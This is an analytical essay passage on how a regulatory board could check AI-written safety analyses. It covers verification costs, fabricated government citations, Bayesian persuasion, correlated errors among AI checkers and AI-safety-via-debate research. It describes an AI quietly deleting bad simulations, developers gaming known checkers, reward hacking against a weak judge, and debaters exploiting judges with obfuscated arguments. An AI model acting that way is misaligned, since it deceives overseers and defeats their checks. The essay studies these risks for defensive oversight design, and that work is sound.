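A ban on AI text would exclude some people who can't type or who speak the official language badly, because they can take part only with AI help. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the exception for people's own use of AI partly to protect those with disabilities. AI can also make up for a lack of time and legal knowledge. Two residents of Kent, in England, built a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on the planning system. It scans a planning application for grounds to object and writes the letter. Experts warn that such tools could bring planning to a halt, but a homeowner facing a professional developer may feel that the tools make the contest fairer.

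Officials can't simply choose the most open system. In the British case, about 91,000 false responses would have drowned out about 28,000 real ones without screening. Strict checks, however, shut out some real people. An agency can reduce this conflict by asking for identity only when it intends to count responses. It can accept an anonymous comment about a failed test, because its engineers can investigate the test without knowing who wrote the comment. But to report that 60% of residents object, it needs to know that the respondents are residents.

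Checking a sample takes much less work than checking everyone. If a share *f* of comments are forged and staff reach *n* randomly chosen senders, the chance of finding at least one forgery is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 10% are forged, 30 conversations give a 96% chance, while if 1% are forged, it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Someone who denies sending a comment could have forgotten it, so the first few denials should lead to a larger sample. Staff would also have to keep trying people who don't answer, because forged names may come with false contact details.

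This check doesn't depend on the quality of the writing, so it would still catch forged names in a campaign run by a far more capable persuader. But such a persuader may not need to forge anything. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI already lead more people to sign real petitions. A campaign could use the same method to persuade thousands of real residents to write to the board, and they would all confirm their comments when staff called, even if the AI had misled them.

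### Making someone answerable

Disclosure can also link a document to a person who will face consequences if it turns out to be false, but this does little against mass anonymous submissions. After almost three years, nobody has publicly identified the organiser of the British bots, so there is nobody to penalise. California's new ban has the same problem, because a prosecutor would have to show who used AI and that they knew they were misrepresenting someone.

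The ban may also miss campaigns that obtain consent. Suppose a platform writes 20,000 different letters and each resident clicks "send" on one. The residents did contact the agency, so the platform has probably not pretended that they did. CiviClick supports SB 1159 and says its platform already complies.

Answerability works better for applicants, because the board knows their names and they need its approval. The developer's engineers have already signed the twelve chapters, so the board could also ask them to declare that the attached list includes every simulation anyone ran on the system, with the result of each. This would be more useful than asking them to declare which parts the AI wrote, from which members would learn little.

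Such a declaration changes the legal position of selective reporting. A developer who left out the heatwaves could no longer defend the analysis by pointing out that every sentence in it is correct, because the omission would make a signed statement false. The board would only have to prove that someone ran a test that isn't on the list, and one log file or one unhappy employee might be enough for that. It would not have to prove that the analysis misled anyone.

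If approval is worth *G* to the developer, the penalty for leaving out the bad results is *F*, and the chance that someone discovers the omission is *d*, then the omission is profitable whenever *G* > *dF*. For example, if approval is worth $50 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter a developer that cares only about money. At a 1% chance, it has to exceed $5 billion, which may be more than the company owns. Most people also care about honesty and their reputations, so smaller penalties will deter many of them.

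An engineer can only vouch for what she knows, so she might sign the declaration in good faith even if the AI system ran the simulations itself and deleted the worst ones. The board could hold the company responsible regardless of what its staff knew, which would give the company a reason to keep its own records of what the system does. But this would penalize honest firms for mistakes, and their lawyers might respond by filing all their data, leaving the board with 50,000 pages instead of twelve chapters. Requiring a standard list with one line per test would limit the volume.

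A signed declaration remains more useful against a highly persuasive AI than a warning label does, because the penalty depends on whether a test was omitted, not on whether a reader felt misled. It would fail if the AI could hide its tests from the people who sign, since omissions would then be harder to discover. Even when the declaration works, the penalty comes only after someone finds the omission, and by then the region may already have had its first heatwave.

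## Independent verification of AI-supplied analysis

Independent verification is meant to find omissions and other flaws in an analysis before the vote, rather than penalise them afterwards. The table lists five checks the grid board could run on the twelve-chapter safety analysis, with invented costs.

| Check | Staff time (person-weeks) | What the board knows if the analysis passes |
|---|---|---|
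| Do the sources exist and support the claims? | 4 | The references are real and relevant |
| Do the numbers recompute from the raw data? | 12 | The arithmetic is right, if the data are genuine |
| Do the conclusions survive other reasonable assumptions? | 30 | They survive the assumptions that staff tried |
| What did the analysis leave out? | 60 | Staff looked for gaps and found none |
| Who chose the question? | 100 | Members still think it is the right question |

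The first figure assumes 300 references at half an hour each. The last figure is high because a different question may require a new study. All five checks would take 206 person-weeks, or 24 people working for the whole sixty-day comment period. In the nuclear demonstration, AI wrote a chapter in about a day. At that speed, the developer's system could write all twelve chapters in under two weeks.

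### References that do not exist

Checking whether a source exists takes a few minutes and gives a nearly certain answer. Yet governments have published official documents with invented references, and outsiders usually discovered the fabrications.

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth A$440,000 (Newsday, 2025), and the report went online in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists that the report was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune, 2025). It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

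The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned of the errors in Deloitte's report on 22 August, when a journalist sent it a list of them, according to letters the department later released. The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she had never written. The journalist also said the report gave a real article the wrong title and cited it in support of a software design principle, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used it to complete citations and summarise a court case. The department complained that nobody had told it that AI caused the errors, and asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back.

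Deloitte corrected the references and said its findings and recommendations had not changed. If that is true, the findings depended little on those references, and checking references would have revealed little about whether the findings were right. The department had commissioned the report as independent assurance. An outside reviewer who uses AI without disclosing it can introduce the kind of error the review is meant to catch.

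Similar cases followed. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes one in Canada, and iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* covers several others. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* and 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva*, a Croatian report on a US court case, explain how people discovered two of these cases.

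| Document | Problem | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's health report for Newfoundland and Labrador (2025) | Fake studies under real researchers' names | The Independent, a news outlet |
| Threat report by the EU's cybersecurity agency (2025) | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong | Researchers at a German university |
| South Africa's draft national AI policy (2026) | At least 6 of 67 references invented | News24 journalists, with confirmation from journal editors |
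| US health department grant notices (2026) | 2 of 7 articles apparently invented, and 3 credited to the wrong journals | An expert witness in a lawsuit against the department |

South Africa's communications minister withdrew the country's AI policy and admitted that his department had failed to spot the fake sources in it before asking the public for comments, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). In the United States, a judge paused new rules for teen pregnancy programmes, partly because the studies behind them seemed not to exist or not to support the claims. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that he called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but according to 24sata, he did not find that the US department had used AI.

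These are only the cases that someone caught, so they can't show how common the problem is. But a modest spot check would probably have exposed the problem. If South African officials had looked up 20 of the 67 references at random, they would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six fakes. If a persuader planted only one false reference, the same check would have a 30% chance of finding it.

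A real source can also fail to support the claim. The law firm Webber Wentzel, quoted in Business Day's *AI policy fiasco shows why oversight matters* (2026), considers slightly misdescribed court findings more insidious than invented cases because they look correct. Someone has to read the source to catch these errors, and the source may itself contain invented references. ABP Live cites a study in *Nature* that found possible invented references in more than 2.5% of academic papers from 2025, up from 0.3% in 2024.

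Better AI systems will probably stop inventing sources. Confirming that the sources exist will then be only weak evidence that an analysis is sound, since a system can deliberately mislead the board while citing 300 real references.

### Why officials skip checks

Experiments suggest that officials trust a computer's advice selectively, although people often explain such failures by automation bias, the tendency to trust that advice over other evidence. *‘Just like I thought’* describes a test in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining a recommendation made no difference to their trust.

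Researchers in the Netherlands asked people to judge teachers after seeing a prediction that conflicted with the rest of the evidence. People followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In one experiment, citizens were more willing to follow an unfavorable prediction, regardless of its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, which may have made them more careful.

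Similarly, the Danish politicians read performance figures in line with their existing attitudes. On the grid board, a member who already wants to approve the system will probably check the analysis least, while a member who dislikes the system may check thoroughly and find real flaws. Having both on the board gives some protection, which is lost if all five members lean the same way.

The board should therefore not rely on suspicion to decide what its staff check. It could fix the list of checks in advance and choose individual claims at random, giving extra weight to those that would change a vote. It would also have to keep up these checks over the years, unlike the Home Office, which checked far fewer asylum summaries after its pilot.

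### Recomputing numbers and changing assumptions

For the second check, the board needs the raw data and its own way of processing them. If the analysis gives the system's fault-free time as 99.5%, an engineer can check this figure by counting the fault hours in the logs with her own program, and how well the analysis is written won't affect her count.

Some claims can be proved mathematically. For example, the developer might prove that the controller can never overload a power line in a particular model of the grid. A small, well-tested program can check each step, even if no engineer on the staff could have found the proof. But the proof applies to the model, and the real grid may behave differently. Logs written by the system itself may also misrepresent the real grid, so the engineer should compare a sample with readings from meters that the developer doesn't control.

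Checking assumptions is harder because many of them are reasonable. Suppose the risk estimate depends on ten assumptions, such as how fast demand rises in hot weather or how quickly operators respond to an alarm. For each, the AI system picks a value that lowers the estimated risk by 7%, too small a difference for anyone to call unreasonable. Together, the ten choices cut the estimate roughly in half, because 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.48. An estimate of 8% becomes 3.9%, which is low enough that a member should vote for approval, since the threshold is just under 5%.

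An engineer who tests these assumptions one at a time would find nothing alarming, because changing any one of them raises the estimate from 3.9% to only 4.2%. She would have to change three together to cross the threshold, and reversing all ten brings the estimate back to 8%. A good check therefore includes a run with every doubtful assumption set against the applicant. That run is also biased, since ten pessimistic choices can make a safe system look dangerous. The board then has to judge where the truth lies between the two estimates.

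### What the analysis leaves out

Selective reporting easily passes the first two checks. Suppose the system fails in 10% of simulated storms, and the developer runs the simulations in batches of 20. Each batch has a 12% chance of showing no failures (0.9²⁰), so a developer that runs twenty batches has a 93% chance of getting at least one with no failures. It can file that batch with its full data, and the board's engineers will find every figure correct when they recompute it.

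The board can choose the storms itself after the developer has submitted a final version of the software. The developer then can't keep running batches of storms until one shows no errors, because it doesn't know which storms the board will use.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made an argument in 1981 that implies selective reporting should fail even without such a rule. They considered sellers who can withhold information but can't lie about it. A buyer who knows the seller has a test result but isn't shown it should assume it is bad. Sellers with fairly good results will then reveal them to avoid that suspicion. Only sellers with the worst results gain nothing by revealing them, so buyers can infer from a seller's silence that the result is among the worst.

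The argument requires the reader to know what information the seller has. A board member who has never thought about heatwaves can't draw any conclusion from their absence from the application. Staff can partly fix this by writing down the evidence they would need for approval before they open the application, because after reading twelve well-organised chapters they are more likely to think of the problem in the developer's terms. The board can then apply the economists' reasoning as a rule, and treat any item on its list that the application omits as a failed test.

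This rule protects against omissions that the staff can think of. They might list heatwaves, cyberattacks and the loss of two lines at once, but miss a fault that appears only when a software update coincides with a public holiday. An opponent who supplies omitted facts may know of the fault, but the board's list will not help if only the AI system has found it.

### Who chose the question

An analysis can be accurate and complete but still answer the wrong question. The developer's chapters might address whether the new system is safer than the existing controls. The board might do better to ask whether it is safer than those controls would be after a cheap upgrade, or whether a trial in one small town would reveal most of the problems. Each question could lead to a different vote, and checking the analysis would not show which question is the right one.

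This check is easiest at the beginning, when the board can write the question before anyone applies and the developer has to answer it. If members decide after six months that they needed a comparison with upgraded controls, someone has to start a new study while the region waits.

A persuader who controls the question or the test has an advantage that fact-checking cannot remove. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He chooses which investigation to run, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

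With no investigation, the judge never convicts. With an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt with probability *x* when the defendant is innocent. After a result that points to guilt, the judge's estimate is

P(guilty | result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

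This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7*x* ≤ 0.3, so the prosecutor sets *x* at 3/7, or about 43%. The investigation then points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The judge convicts 60% of the time, although she knows only 30% of defendants are guilty.

No other investigation could win more convictions. Before the judge sees the result, her possible final estimates must average out to her starting estimate of 0.3. She convicts only when her estimate is at least 0.5, so if she convicts with probability *P*, that average is at least 0.5*P*. Since the average is 0.3, *P* can't exceed 0.6.

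The judge reasons correctly, but the investigation is worthless to her. Half the people she convicts are innocent, so 30% of her verdicts are wrong. She would have been wrong just as often if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. A fact-checker would confirm everything in the prosecutor's report.

The same reasoning applies to the grid board, with a stricter threshold. The member who puts the risk at 8% will approve only if it falls to 1/21 or lower. With a perfect test, she would approve 92% of the time and reject every unsafe system. The developer would prefer a test that passes every safe system and also passes an unsafe one with probability *y*. She will still approve after a pass if 0.08*y* / (0.92 + 0.08*y*) ≤ 1/21, which allows *y* to be as high as 57.5%. At that level she would approve more than half of unsafe systems, and each approval would be justified given the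 test result. The developer could get such a test by simulating a heatwave of 34 degrees when the region has seen 41.

This advantage disappears if the board designs the test. But the board may lack the skill to do so if only the developer's AI system can identify which grid conditions are dangerous. Asking that system for a list of suitable tests would return the choice to the developer.

### Language models in the prosecutor's place

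Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the theory of Kamenica and Gentzkow to test how well AI models persuade. One model argued for a claim taken from collections of human debates, and a second, smaller model then rated its position on the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). DeepSeek-R1, the best persuader, raised support by an average of 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it by 0.14 and 1.04 points, and GPT-4o by 0.06 and 0.62.

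The stronger models also varied their messages more from round to round, which Cheng and You interpret as a sign that the models adapted what they disclosed. When the researchers trained a small model by rewarding it for persuading, its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also became better at persuading two other models that were not used in its training.

The receivers in this experiment were AI models, and the results depended heavily on which model received the message. DeepSeek-R1's gain from a single message was 0.23 points with one receiver and 1.48 with another. In a separate check, 45 people read some of the transcripts, and their answers suggested that the first receiver had changed its position in reasonable directions, but this is weak evidence of how an official would react.

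Unlike the prosecutor, the persuading model also did not choose a test in advance and did not have to report honestly. The experiment therefore shows that models gain from repeated, adaptive argument, but not that they would find the investigation that wins convictions in 60% of cases. Finding it takes only a few lines of algebra, though, which a system that can write a safety analysis should be able to do.

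### AI as the checker

Human checking takes so long that AI checkers are attractive. An AI system could look up all 300 references in minutes, rewrite the developer's calculations and try thousands of combinations of assumptions. A board with ten engineers may have no other way to finish the work before the vote. The obvious precaution is to use several AI systems from different companies, so that one catches what another misses.

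How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make correlated errors, which are mistakes they make together because they share training, data or assumptions. Suppose each of three checkers misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that half the time all three share one outcome, and otherwise they err independently. The chance that all three miss the flaw is then

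0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

or 10.4%, which is 13 times as high. Hiring more checkers would barely help, because the shared half contributes 10% however many there are.

Whether the checkers' errors are independent could change a vote. Suppose a member thinks there is a 40% chance that a chapter contains a hidden flaw serious enough to make the system unsafe. The three checkers never raise false alarms, and they find nothing. If their errors are independent, she should lower her estimate to 0.5% and approve. If the checkers share outcomes half the time, she should lower it only to 6.5%, which is still above her threshold for approval.

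Real models look more like the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

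Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to decide which of two responses was better in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.5 in the invented example. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

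A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of checkers and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Three checkers with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 1.4 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models, from seven families, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

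Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. The pattern is similar for legal questions, which have clearer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

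At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of those questions, which suggests that the board should have an engineer investigate whenever any checker objects, rather than count votes. In the invented example with shared outcomes, three checkers let 10.4% of flaws through under this rule, compared with 15.2% if two of the three had to object. The rule also produces more false alarms. If each checker independently objects to 10% of sound claims, engineers will have to investigate 27% of those claims.

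Choosing dissimilar checkers also helps. Hossain and colleagues found that top models from different companies shared about as many errors as top models from one company, so changing the supplier adds little. Errors correlated far less between top models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (0.07 on average), than between top models from different companies (0.42). A panel of six top models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.9 for the six top models alone. But the mixed panel's majority was right slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models make many mistakes.

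The board can measure its own checkers by planting known flaws in copies of old applications. If it plants 50 flaws and each checker misses 20% of them, fewer than one flaw on average would get past every checker if they err independently, compared with about five if they share outcomes half the time. The test is cheap and doesn't require anyone to know how the models work, but planted flaws are probably easier to find than flaws a skilled persuader has chosen to hide.

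A developer that knows which AI checkers the board uses can also practise by running them on its own drafts and submitting the first one that passes. If each draft independently has a 10.4% chance of getting a flaw past all three checkers, twenty drafts give an 89% chance that at least one gets through. The board should keep its choice of checkers secret and change it between applications. This can't fully prevent practice, because there are few top models and the developer can test its drafts on all of them.

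### How well verification holds up

Recomputation and proof should work however skilled the persuader is. A count of fault hours is the same whether a student or a far more capable AI wrote the chapter. These checks could improve as AI does if developers have to supply their claims in a form that simple programs can test. The board has to insist on that form, because developers can persuade people more easily with prose.

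Forecasts are much harder to verify because the data needed to check them don't exist yet. Suppose the developer forecasts one major blackout in 50 years, and the true rate is one in 10. The chance of five years without a blackout is 90% at the forecast rate and 59% at the true rate, so even a long and successful trial would do little to show which rate is right. The board can check the method and the forecaster's record on common events, but a system that is honest and accurate about ordinary winters can still mislead the board about the rare summer that could cause a major blackout.

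Independent testing protects only partly against selective reporting. The results of tests that the board designs and runs don't depend on how persuasive the AI system is. But a far more capable system would know more about the grid than the staff do, and could guess which gaps in the board's list of tests the staff won't notice.

Verification helps least with questions of value. The threshold of just under 5% came from treating a wrongful approval as twenty times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the ratio were ten, the threshold would be 9%, and a member who put the risk at 8% should vote yes. A single line pricing an hour without power could build the lower ratio into an analysis. Engineers could confirm that the developer copied the price correctly from a respected study, but they couldn't tell the members whether it is right for a region where some people need electric heating to survive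 a cold week.

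## Adversarial briefing: giving the official the opposing case

Under adversarial briefing, someone whose job is to defeat the application writes the opposing case, with the same data, time and access to the system as the developer. The board members then compare two cases instead of assessing one. The opponent has a strong reason to ask whether the price of an hour without power suits a region with cold winters, while an engineer who checks the developer's figures has little reason to ask.

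This makes a member's task much easier. She no longer has to think of heatwaves herself, and only has to look at the log file in which the opponent found the missing simulations. The opponent now does the hard work of searching, so the safeguard depends on how good that search is.

### When rival parties reveal the truth

In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when a decision-maker can safely rely on people who want something from her. The interested parties in their model all know the facts and, like the sellers in Milgrom's 1981 argument, can withhold them but not lie. If an official is about to make a decision she would not make with full information, and at least one party prefers the fully informed decision, that party gains by showing her what she is missing. She therefore ends up making the fully informed decision. This works even if she isn't suspicious and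 doesn't understand anyone's strategy, as long as she responds sensibly to the facts she is shown.

Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica extended this in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) to advocates who choose which investigations to run. They found that competition can't reduce the information revealed, provided each side can add any test to those the other side has run. When the advocates' interests are directly opposed, competition tends to reveal all the information.

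The grid case shows why. When the developer alone designed the test, it could pass 57.5% of unsafe systems and leave the member's estimate of the risk exactly at her threshold of 1/21 after a pass. Now let a rival supplier run a second test on the systems that passed. The rival chooses one that flags every unsafe system and also 90% of safe ones. After a flag, her estimate is

(1/21) / (1/21 + 0.9 × 20/21) = 1/19

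or about 5.3%, so she refuses. The flag appears in 19 cases out of 21, which means the developer loses about 90% of the approvals it expected. It can respond with a more revealing test, and the rival can respond to that. The contest stops only when the tests show for certain whether the system is safe, because any remaining doubt gives one side something to exploit.

These results can fail for three reasons. First, the parties may share an interest. If every AI controller on the market struggles in hot weather, neither the developer nor a rival supplier of AI controllers wants the board to ask about heatwaves. Second, showing a fact takes no effort in the models, but in practice one side may be much better at finding facts and explaining them. Third, one side may hold facts that the other can't get, such as logs on the developer's own servers.

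The board can deal with the first problem by choosing an opponent who sells nothing similar, and with the third by making full access a condition of applying. Unequal skill is harder to fix with a rule.

### People who are told to disagree

Managers have used two main forms of organised disagreement. A devil's advocate criticises a proposal without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second team builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate.

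In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus-seeking in groups of business students making recommendations about a company. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was best at exposing hidden assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on a single expert's advice, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent.

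An assigned critic seems to work less well than a sincere one. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared group members who really disagreed with members who had openly been assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the rest of the group to produce more and better ideas. The role-players did worse even when the group knew they believed what they were arguing. Role-played dissent also seemed to make people think of more support for their original view, perhaps because they felt they had now heard the other side.

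On the grid board, a staff engineer who takes a turn as critic and returns to her regular work the next day may produce this effect. Members could approve the system with more confidence than before, after hearing objections that nobody in the room believed.

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a more demanding arrangement for American presidents, which he called multiple advocacy. Officials who really held different views would argue them in front of the president, and a neutral manager would ensure each got a fair hearing. He required enough time for debate, the president's participation, and no great inequality among the advocates in power, competence, information, analytical staff or skill in persuasion. If one side was much weaker, the manager was supposed to strengthen it.

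### Team B

Four years later, the US government tried a version without that balance. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders use the same secret material to write a rival to the agency's estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet aims under the historian Richard Pipes. The team acknowledged in its report that the organisers had picked members known for taking a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agency did.

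Team B concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions, but several of Team B's own claims turned out to be wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, points out that Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the real number was about 235. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that such a system might already be in use.

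The two sides met in late 1976. Cahn reports that the agency's mostly junior analysts were no match for veterans such as Paul Nitze, who had argued about nuclear strategy in Washington for decades. The outcome had little to do with the quality of the evidence.

As defenders of the exercise point out, the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s, so there was good reason to challenge it. But a challenger chosen for its conclusion will reach that conclusion whether or not the agency has made a mistake. The grid board would face the same problem if it hired a critic known for opposing all automation. The critic would tell the board about the heatwaves if the developer had hidden them, but would also make an alarming case against a safe system. The developer therefore needs the right to reply, and the opponent's claims need the same checks as the application.

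### Debates between AI systems

AI researchers have studied adversarial briefing because they face a problem similar to the board's. They need to judge the work of systems that may know more than they do. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed letting two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

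"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing them.

Akbir Khan and colleagues reported a similar gain with human judges in 2024. Two AIs debated the answer to a question about a story that the judges could not see. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could tell which quotations were genuine. Judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% without help. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging if AI systems become better at persuasion.

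But these judges lacked facts, which the debaters supplied in a form that nobody could fake. People who already have a view and can't check what the debaters say are harder to help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged the groups so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

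Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which the researchers had assigned either the true or the false answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would have scored 50%. About half of the improvement could have come from making people who were wrong less sure. That still has some value for a board, since a member who becomes unsure about the risk might ask for another test.

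The way individual judgments were combined also affected accuracy. When Carro and colleagues counted individual answers after the debate and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other participants did not improve accuracy further. The grid board's members could copy this method by writing down a provisional vote and a confidence level after reading both briefs and before talking to one another.

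Having an AI judge make the comparison looks less promising. With the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

### What makes a critic useful

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, as the board can see the whole application.

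Hearing the opposing case helped three of five pairings of strong and weak models, raising their scores for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters because accepting one is the mistake a safety board fears most.

In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither was true of the other two pairings. One of those two judges worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when a critic was also present. In the rest, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the result suggests that a busy member who knows an opponent has read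 the chapters may stop reading them herself.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of rebuttal hardly changed the verdicts. On the programming problems, a second adviser arguing for the same side did not provide the same benefit as a critic, even though it used as much computing power. The board can therefore ask for one written brief against the application and avoid a live debate, where AI has already beaten expert debaters.

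A critic can also win when it is wrong, but in one experiment adding a critic still helped. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model was trained to criticise each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

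In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting the critic to 150 words solved this, though Kenton and colleagues note that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle point. The grid board would need a longer limit, but without any limit an opponent could overwhelm it with 5,000 pages of objections to a safe system.

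### Arguing against one's own belief

Nemeth's distinction between sincere and assigned dissent may have a counterpart in AI. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They treated an answer as a model's belief if it stayed the same when they repeated and reworded the question. This test left 145 questions. The models then debated in front of another AI system.

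All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when a different AI system compared individual arguments without knowing their source, it rated those that contradicted the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold takes more effort and produces more elaborate text, as lying does in people. It's uncertain whether this explanation applies to AI, and the study used no human judges. Still, the results are a reason not to choose an opposing brief because it reads best.

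Two other findings affect how the board should run the process. When the models could choose a side and had a description of the judge, they often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour. The opposing AI should therefore have a fixed side and no information about the members' views. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a large advantage. So if the opponent replies to the chapters, the board should let the developer respond briefly to the opponent, and members should see both replies together.

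### Flaws that nobody can point to

Even two equally skilled and well-informed sides may fail to bring out the truth. In *Debate update* (around 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people testing the 2018 proposal, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

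Suppose the developer's AI system argues in 1,000 steps that the grid will remain stable. The opponent's own simulation shows a collapse, so at least one step must be wrong. But each step looks reasonable, and finding the bad one might take years of computing. If a member asks which step is wrong, the opponent can only guess, with a one in 1,000 chance of being right. Even if each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only about 37%.

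The member also can't solve the problem by distrusting every long argument, since a sound analysis of a power grid is long too. An honest developer with a correct 1,000-step argument and a dishonest one with a flawed argument may look the same to her, because in both cases the opponent objects but can't find a faulty step.

One possible solution is to make the developer write down every detail a person would need to check the argument, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version may be impossibly long even when the version an AI system can check is short. Debate is meant to avoid this by following one line of dispute down to a small question. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that in an idealised debate the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the record, and that this part grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. That efficiency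 doesn't help if the opponent can't tell which line of dispute to follow.

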